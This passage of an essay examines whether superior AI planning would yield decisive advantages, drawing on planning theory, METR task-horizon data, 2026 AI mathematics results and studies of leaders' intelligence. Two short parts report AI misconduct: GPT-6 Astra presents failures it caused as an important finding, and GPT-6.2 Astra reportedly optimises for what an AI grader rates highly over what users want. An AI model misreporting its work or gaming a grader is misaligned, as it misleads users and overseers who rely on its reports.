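Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this problem mathematically. Their planner learns from limited data how its actions change the world, and then acts as if the resulting model were correct. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Researchers often convert γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives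 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the horizon over which we judge the planner's results from the one it uses to plan. Let *L* be the first and *H* the second. They proved an upper limit on how much the planner loses compared with the best possible plan. If we measure the loss in units of the largest reward available in one step, it is very probably no more than

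(L − H) + 2H²ε

The first term is the loss from ignoring rewards beyond the planning horizon. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The model's possible error, ε, halves when the planner has four times as much data.

If we ignore that ε depends slightly on *H*, the total is smallest when *H* = 1/(4ε). With ε = 0.025, the best horizon is 10 steps. Four times as much data would reduce ε to 0.0125 and extend the best horizon to 20. These numbers show the direction of the effect but not its real size, because the limit is very loose. When *L* is 100 and *H* is 10, the formula allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100.

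In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions, and set the true discount factor at 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose as the planner got more data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps.

They explain this as overfitting. If a planner looks only at immediate rewards, only one policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) can be best. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in such a world could be best, depending on how the world works. Like the firm with ten elaborate plans, the planner then has many more chances to choose one that looks good only because of errors in its data.

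In random worlds, the effects of an action probably fade within a few steps, so planners lose little by ignoring the distant future. A firm that builds a factory may own it for decades, so I expect its best planning horizon to be much longer, but the reason for shortening the horizon when the model is poor still applies.

Limited computing power has a similar effect. In another experiment, the planner had the correct rules of a test problem but could explore only a sample of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

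According to these results, a poor model limits how far ahead it is worth planning, for a machine as much as for a human. But a machine with a better model or more computing power could usefully plan further ahead than its rivals.

Randomness alone doesn't shorten the useful planning horizon. In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, a planner that knows the exact probabilities and has enough computing power should use the full horizon, even though it can't predict what will happen. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the odds and can plan its finances for years. Irreducible error therefore limits forecasts more directly than it limits plans. A ten-year corporate strategy is harder to plan because nobody knows the odds very well.

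A planner can also look further ahead on some subjects than on others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error (2019)* describes a method that estimates how much error the model accumulates from each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. The method learned more efficiently than those it was compared with. A firm might similarly plan decades ahead for the ageing of its customers but only a year or two for its competitors' prices.

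### Mistakes in carrying out a plan

A good plan can still fail because someone makes a mistake carrying it out. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins everything, the chance of completing *n* steps is p^n. That chance falls to one half after about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable, and after about 693 steps when each is 99.9% reliable. Raising reliability by less than one percentage point therefore allows plans ten times as long with the same chance of success.

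This limit is separate from the limit on foresight. A machine that forecast no better than its human rivals could still complete much longer plans if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution separately from planning. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to plan or know anything else. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of still having the correct total after 15 turns.

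The models also became less reliable as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with false histories containing different numbers of errors. The more errors a history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn when it reasoned first.

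Agents can also repair mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but checks each step, catches nine mistakes out of ten and tries again. Only about 0.1% of its steps now go wrong unnoticed, so its chance of having made no uncorrected mistake falls to 50% after nearly 700 steps instead of 69. This works well for checkable tasks, whose results someone can quickly and easily judge right or wrong, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. It helps much less when mistakes take a long time to show, as when a firm enters the wrong market and doesn't find out for three years.

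The formula doesn't apply to errors with a common cause. Suppose all hundred steps of a plan depend on one assumption that is 70% likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong. The plan then has a 70% chance of success, not 0.7^100, which is practically zero. Carrying out the steps more carefully wouldn't raise that 70%. The firm would need a better model of its market, so that it could choose a better plan.

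### How long a task can AI agents complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

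METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new fault can count as a long task.

The best models' horizons have grown very quickly. In early 2025 they had been doubling about every seven months, and the longest was 59 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with that collection are unreliable.

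METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

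The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's early results fitted a simple rule well, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's 50% horizon would then be like a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

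The rule also predicts how much shorter a task must be if we want the agent to be more reliable. The horizon for 80% success should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success should be about one seventieth of it. Ord noted that humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting their own mistakes, or the most able people may simply have kept succeeding at the longer tasks.

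More recent success rates for AI also decline slowly as tasks get longer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length should square the success rate, giving about 21%. Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

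Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its success rate drops by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only 7% between nine-hour and ten-hour tasks, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The agent's failure rate is constant during every task, but the curve makes it look as if the agent grows more reliable as it works.

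Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If some tasks are harder for the agent than others, repeated attempts at the same task will tend to have the same result. METR found this pattern with GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no clear evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise, although it relies on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data.

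OpenAI's results also varied widely with the kind of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its finished models. So a plan can fail because the agent can't do one kind of step, even if it is extremely reliable at all the others.

### From long tasks to long strategies

The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, rightly objects that METR's 50% success rate is a low standard, and most employers would agree. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, METR's original paper, found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. By METR's estimate for early 2026, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reviewers also judged at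 least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) criticises the sample of human testers as small and biased. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measurements with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR's human testers come to each task without any background, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap, but it would still leave a factor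 of three or four. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

None of this shows that progress has stopped. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October. If task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week to ten years of full-time work by the middle of 2029, after about nine doublings.

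Even then, an agent that could do ten years of software work wouldn't necessarily be good at running a firm for ten years. METR's task lengths measure how much work a task needs, not how long the world takes to respond. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones: a program can score METR's tasks automatically, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. A chief executive has competitors, a budget and customers who may not come back. Lee notes that goals also change during real projects, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work succeeded.

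Long-term planning is also harder to train. An AI system can practise a software task thousands of times and have a computer check each attempt, but it cannot practise running a real firm for ten years that many times. Simulations might help, but only if they are accurate enough.

### Does a ten-year strategy need a ten-year forecast?

Firms can pursue distant goals without planning every step. A battery maker might decide to become the cheapest producer in its market, and reconsider each year which materials to buy and which factories to expand. It needs to be fairly confident that people will still want cheap batteries in ten years, but it doesn't have to predict which chemistry will be cheapest by then, because it can switch as it learns more.

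But a short planning horizon can make a firm miss good investments. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million a year for three years and then earns $15 million a year for the next seven. It makes a profit of $75 million over the decade, but a three-year plan would show only a loss of $30 million. A firm can protect itself with a simple rule, such as always spending 5% of its revenue on research. Setting such a rule takes a judgement about the long run, but the firm doesn't have to forecast what its researchers will discover.

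Barak and Edelman give a good argument that this does not restore the case for a large AI advantage. If a simple direction and frequent revision are enough, elaborate plans add little, so a machine gains little from being able to make them. They suggest that great chief executives' instincts are often about which measure matters most, such as market share or short-term profit. Humans can make such choices and leave the short-term work to AI.

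I think this is right about elaborate plans, and it rules out one popular picture of how a superintelligence would win. But the AI-run firm could still choose a better direction, or recognise sooner that it should change course. It could also make longer commitments if it had a more accurate model. A firm that changes direction every year will never finish a factory that takes five years to build. If the AI-run firm can tell which five-year projects are worth finishing and its rival can't, it has an advantage even though both follow simple strategies.

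Jiang and colleagues chose a planning horizon by splitting the data into parts, making plans of different lengths from some parts and testing them on the rest. The method came close to the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. In principle, a firm could do something similar with its own records to find out how far ahead it should plan. But 20 years of records contain 80 quarters and only two separate decades, so the firm could learn quite a lot about whether its quarterly plans work and almost nothing about its ten-year plans.

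## Does the number of possibilities defeat better search?

Even a firm with a perfect model of its market couldn't examine every plan open to it. If it has ten options each month, it has 100 possible plans for the next two months and 10^120 for the next ten years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth, called combinatorial explosion, is the basis of a separate argument that a machine would plan only slightly better than people.

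Chess players have about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^d positions. For ten half-moves, a computer that examines a billion positions a second needs about 32 days. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 39 days for twelve half-moves. In general, a thousand times more computing buys

ln(1000) / ln(35) ≈ 1.9

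half-moves.

Chess programs can skip many of these positions without changing their final choice, a technique called pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If one reply to the second move wins the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without examining the other 34 replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions. Searching ten half-moves ahead then takes a tenth of a second, and a thousand times more computing adds nearly four half-moves instead of two.

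Pruning slows the growth in the number of possibilities, but good judgement of positions helps more, because the program can then ignore moves that look bad without first proving that they are. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this judgement by playing millions of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

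In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones used the board game Hex to measure how far better judgement from training can replace search during play. Ten times more computing during training could replace about fifteen times more during play. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Jones noted that the same result follows from a very simple model in which each player draws one random strategy for each unit of computing, and whoever draws the best one wins. In that model, a player with ten times the computing power would win ten games out of eleven. So the number of extra half-moves a player can search is a poor guide to its advantage in a contest, because seeing slightly further than the opponent is often enough to win.

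### The argument from hardness

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the problem gets bigger. For problems in the class P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take much longer. For problems in PSPACE, the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long the calculation takes.

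Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that a general form of planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. In this form, the planner has a list of yes-or-no facts, a goal, and a set of actions that each require certain facts and change some facts. Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks, the shortest solution has 2^64 − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second.

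In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes how people argue from such results to a limit on superintelligence. In this argument, most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gains only slightly more, and has little effect on the world.

Gwern quotes a version of this argument from Ramez Naam, who pointed out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still find molecules hard to simulate. Naam also suggested that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as able as its human designers could then design a successor only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as able as those humans, or about 70% as able as itself.

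Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor just as capable. Even if each further improvement requires more computing than the last, progress has to stop only if the supply of computing is fixed.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst cases and exact answers. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But according to Gwern, people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference too small to matter much to a delivery company.

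Protein folding was another of Naam's examples. Predicting the shape of a chain of amino acids may be exponentially hard in the worst case, but living things mostly use proteins that fold reliably. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures and predicts many others well.

The classes also leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the theory's idea of efficiency to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to call an algorithm efficient and found that he had no definition. Recht argues that the field went on to solve the puzzles its definitions created and neglected practical efficiency. For example, a method that takes n^10 steps to handle n items counts as efficient, while one that takes 1.01^n steps doesn't. With 1,000 items, the first method needs 10^30 steps and the second needs about 21,000.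 The first doesn't become faster until there are more than about 9,000 items.

For a contest between firms, Gwern's most important reply seems to be that a hardness result applies to humans as much as to machines. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players. AlphaGo was subject to the same limit as they were but came much closer to it. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, but would only need better imperfect shortcuts than ours.

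An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Spies who can't break a code can steal the key or tamper with the computer before it reaches the customer. Leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency did both.

A commenter on the forum version, *Complexity no bar to AI*, replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially if one asks how hard it is to find an approximate answer in an average case. That is fair, since cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, and even a superintelligence would almost certainly fail to guess a well-chosen 256-bit key. But to argue that business strategy leaves little room for improvement, one would have to show that it resembles guessing a key more than planning a delivery route, which doesn't follow from planning being PSPACE-complete.

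### What changed when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern also warned that some hardness results rest on conjectures that might be false. One of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which one must set *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

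Models from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where the O hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but only just. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is about 0.97*n* for a million variables and 0.84*n* for a trillion. Older methods for 3-SAT already have exponents below 0.4*n*, so the new one is unlikely to be faster at any size that people use. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, puts the point where Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force at 10^10000 variables. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, according to an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

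For planning, the consequences depend on how long the plans are. If we want only plans of modest length, a computer can translate the problem into a logic problem like 3-SAT, but the translation adds a great many variables. One satellite-scheduling problem that Gwern cites has 989,250 possible actions and 5,185 facts. For a plan with 20 time steps, it becomes a logic problem with

20 × (989,250 + 5,185) ≈ 19.89 million

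variables. Trying every sequence of 20 actions would mean examining about 10^120 sequences. The new algorithm's guarantee, applied to 19.89 million variables, is far worse even than that. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the refutation gives nothing new. Meanwhile, an ordinary planning program solved the satellite problem in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, because the problem had a structure that the program could exploit.

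As far as anyone knows, the refutation doesn't make the general, PSPACE-complete form of planning any easier. But it removes support from results that assumed the hypothesis, including any about planning, although Fortnow notes that those results may still be true. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, was still open in early December, according to *Quanta Magazine*. A proof that P and NP differ would establish that no method solves every general planning problem quickly, but it wouldn't show which of two firms plans better.

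The refutation also weakens a common reason for believing in limits, which is that many able people have looked for something better and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), drafted two years ago and now published on the same blog, gives this as the main reason theorists believed that certain problems had no faster algorithms. One was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. AI has since refuted the 3SUM conjecture as well. The improvement is tiny, from about n^2 steps to n^1.9992 (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. But it shows that the failed searches were weaker evidence than they looked. They had not convinced Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, who had publicly doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years.

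### Searching without foresight

A searcher who can test each candidate cheaply needs little foresight, because it only has to recognise success when it finds it. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being right, and a computer can check every attempt. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

The searcher doesn't have to know in advance which attempt will work, and the failures cost only computing time.

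An imperfect check is much less useful. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. Among 100,000 attempts, about 100 will be right and 999 will be wrong but accepted, so only one accepted answer in eleven is right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion.

A firm has both types of problem. It can test a delivery schedule or a program within minutes. It could also generate a million ten-year strategies, but it could choose among them today only by forecasting how each would turn out, so the limits on forecasting apply again. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which local projects are getting money, and read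 the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Readers can judge the newsletter now, but nobody can say whether the business will earn $20,000 until the year is over.

### Headroom in mathematics

Mathematics is an ideal subject for this kind of search, and the results of 2026 show that human mathematicians were well below the ceiling.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and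 confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the map impossible to reverse. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must therefore have narrowed the search to promising candidates.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a standard infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

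Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, shows how quickly the limits of an AI system can become outdated. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt that had failed by August but improved a longstanding result on a related problem. AI proved the hypothesis in November. The blogger Zvi, who had not yet studied the proof, mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it came via Claude and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

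Companies choose which successes to announce, so we can't tell from these results how often the models fail. But a single correct proof is enough to show headroom, because it shows that people had missed something they could have found. Similarly, the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

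The advantage over AI-assisted humans is smaller. People posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof a month later. They say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that others can quickly learn what a powerful searcher discovers if the searcher publishes it. But a firm that found a better battery by the same kind of search could patent it or keep the recipe secret.

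### A ceiling, or too little feedback?

The same models that solve famous problems do worse at ordinary office work. In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the standard they expect of each other, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models averaged 65%.

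*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the mistakes. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks requiring judgement.

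No model met the employee standard on any task in November's round. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they couldn't have improved their output much by making many attempts and choosing the best.

Epoch's employees do the same work to the required standard, so a limit on how well the tasks can be done can't explain these failures. Such a limit could only restrict how far a future model might surpass the employees. There may be little room to improve on a simple chart that is already clear. There could be much more room in choosing what to research, where one good idea can be worth more than a hundred competent reports.

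Poor training feedback more plausibly explains the present gap. A computer can mark millions of proofs, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is good, and an AI grader used instead can be fooled. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and poor at working out what the user wanted. In Epoch's November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's benchmark index. Something other than the ability that benchmarks measure must account for those 17 points, and differences in training are the obvious candidate. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

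The gap is also closing in places. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The best average score rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though the rounds may not be exactly comparable. In November, however, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani wrote that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing.

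Developers can get better feedback on charts and research plans by paying skilled people to judge them. They can't do the same for ten-year strategies, because the delay and luck that make results hard to predict also make them hard to learn from. A low ceiling on performance and a lack of feedback are therefore likely to occur together in long-term strategy. Suppose one strategy wins 55% of contests between two firms and another wins 50%. It would take about 400 contests for the better strategy's expected win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. A human chief executive might see three or four ten-year contests in a career.

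## Does greater intelligence bring success in leadership and persuasion?

Barak and Edelman treat the leaders that companies and voters have long chosen as evidence of how much intelligence helps in leadership, since nobody has run hundreds of ten-year contests between firms to measure it. They argue that if leading well depended mainly on processing a lot of information quickly, leaders should come from roughly the top 0.1% on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above average. Most don't, so Barak and Edelman expect superior intelligence to help a machine much less as a chief executive than as an engineer.

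### How intelligent are leaders?

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades nearly every young man took military enlistment tests at 18 or 19. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the results with the men's later careers. A written test of reasoning gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, where 5 covers the middle fifth of the population and each step is about half a standard deviation. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored 5 or more and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as perseverance, initiative and tolerance of stress.

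The average man had a cognitive score of 5.1. These are the average scores for men born between 1951 and 1980 in several occupations in 2011. The last column counts everyone in the occupation, including women and others without scores.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | People in occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 247 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 320 |
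| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6,825 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6,885 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,470 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5,308 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 248 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 29,514 |

The chief executives of the larger companies were about 0.8 standard deviations above the average man in intelligence, and doctors were about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

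Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used similar data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least $1.3 billion had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, a better personality rating than 92%, and higher pay than 99.9%. He was in the top 5% when the two scores were combined with height, which also helped predict who became a chief executive, but more than 60,000 men had a better combination.

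Barak and Edelman are therefore right that leaders are clever but rarely exceptional. It is less clear that more intelligence wouldn't help them.

### Do the returns flatten at the top?

Average scores rise with rank in business and politics. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians scored well above their own brothers. Adams and colleagues found that pay and company size rose almost linearly with each trait, but people with the same scores had very different careers.

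Their figures also show no sign that the benefit of intelligence levels off at high scores. Men with a cognitive score of 6 or less were 75% of the population but only 31% of the chief executives of the largest companies. Men who scored 7 were 13% of the population and 31% of these chief executives, those who scored 8 were 8% and 21%, and those who scored 9, the top score, were 4% and 17%. Relative to their numbers, men with the top score held these jobs more than four times as often as the average man, compared with about two and a half times for those who scored 7 or 8. There were only about 150 such chief executives, so the differences between the highest scores are uncertain.

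The test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, so it can't show how intelligence relates to leadership success within that group. In reply to a critic, Barak guessed that being three standard deviations above average instead of two helps a chief executive less than it helps a mathematician. He called the guess only partially justified, and the Swedish data can neither confirm nor refute it.

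Long-run studies of very able children can distinguish between people at that level. The best known is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. It gave children of about 13 a university entrance test and followed the high scorers for decades. Even within the top 1% in mathematics, those in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter. So in science, greater ability still brings more success within the top 1%. But Barak would expect this for achievements like patents and doctorates, and they are weak evidence about running a company.

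### Why the cleverest people don't hold every top job

Barak asked his critics why nobody selects chief executives from among the most intelligent people, if intelligence is so useful to leaders. One answer is that people chosen for several qualities at once have, on average, less of each than people chosen for that quality alone.

Suppose 16 independent traits matter equally for leading a company, intelligence is one of them, and boards always choose from the best 0.1% of people on the total. Those people are on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but on any one trait they are only

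3.37 / √16 ≈ 0.84

standard deviations above it. That is about what the Swedish data show for the heads of larger companies. Yet in this example intelligence has no diminishing returns at all, because an extra standard deviation of it helps the cleverest candidate exactly as much as the least clever one.

Intelligence isn't very important in the example either. An extra standard deviation of intelligence raises a candidate's total by only a quarter of a standard deviation, so a brilliant person with average energy and social skills would rarely get the job. Adams and colleagues found something similar among men working as managers. For every one who ran a large company, more than a hundred had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Boards seem to pass over plenty of cleverer candidates, presumably because of experience or other qualities the army didn't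 measure.

But a machine could be exceptional in more than one trait. Perseverance and tolerance of stress counted towards the leadership score, and software can work without rest or anxiety. It might be worse at earning people's trust, however.

Several critics also objected that humans differ too little in intelligence for us to learn much about machines from these comparisons. Suppose all the couriers in a city cycle at between 15 and 20 kilometres an hour. Who delivers the most parcels might depend more on knowing the streets than on speed, but we couldn't infer from this how many parcels a courier with a van could deliver.

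Barak accepted that he couldn't rule out a large change far above the human range, but he saw no evidence for one and gave a theoretical reason to doubt it. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thought humans had passed a similar threshold long ago, so the resources of a whole society now mattered more than the intelligence of any one member. But a firm often needs its answers quickly, and passing the threshold doesn't guarantee speed. A computer from the 1950s is universal in this sense too, but it is far too slow to compete with a modern data centre.

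Finally, pay and position aren't the same as performance. A board might choose a confident speaker over a better strategist, and a chief executive might be rich because she joined a growing industry. To measure performance more directly, Adams and colleagues followed chief executives who moved between companies. The men's traits explained even less of the variation in how their firms behaved and performed than of the variation in pay. Of all the Swedish results, this one best supports Barak and Edelman. But company results depend heavily on luck, which can hide small, valuable improvements. If a better chief executive adds 1% to the value of a $10 billion company, the $100 million gain would be very hard to detect among ordinary movements in share prices.

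### An AI chief executive against a human with AI advisers

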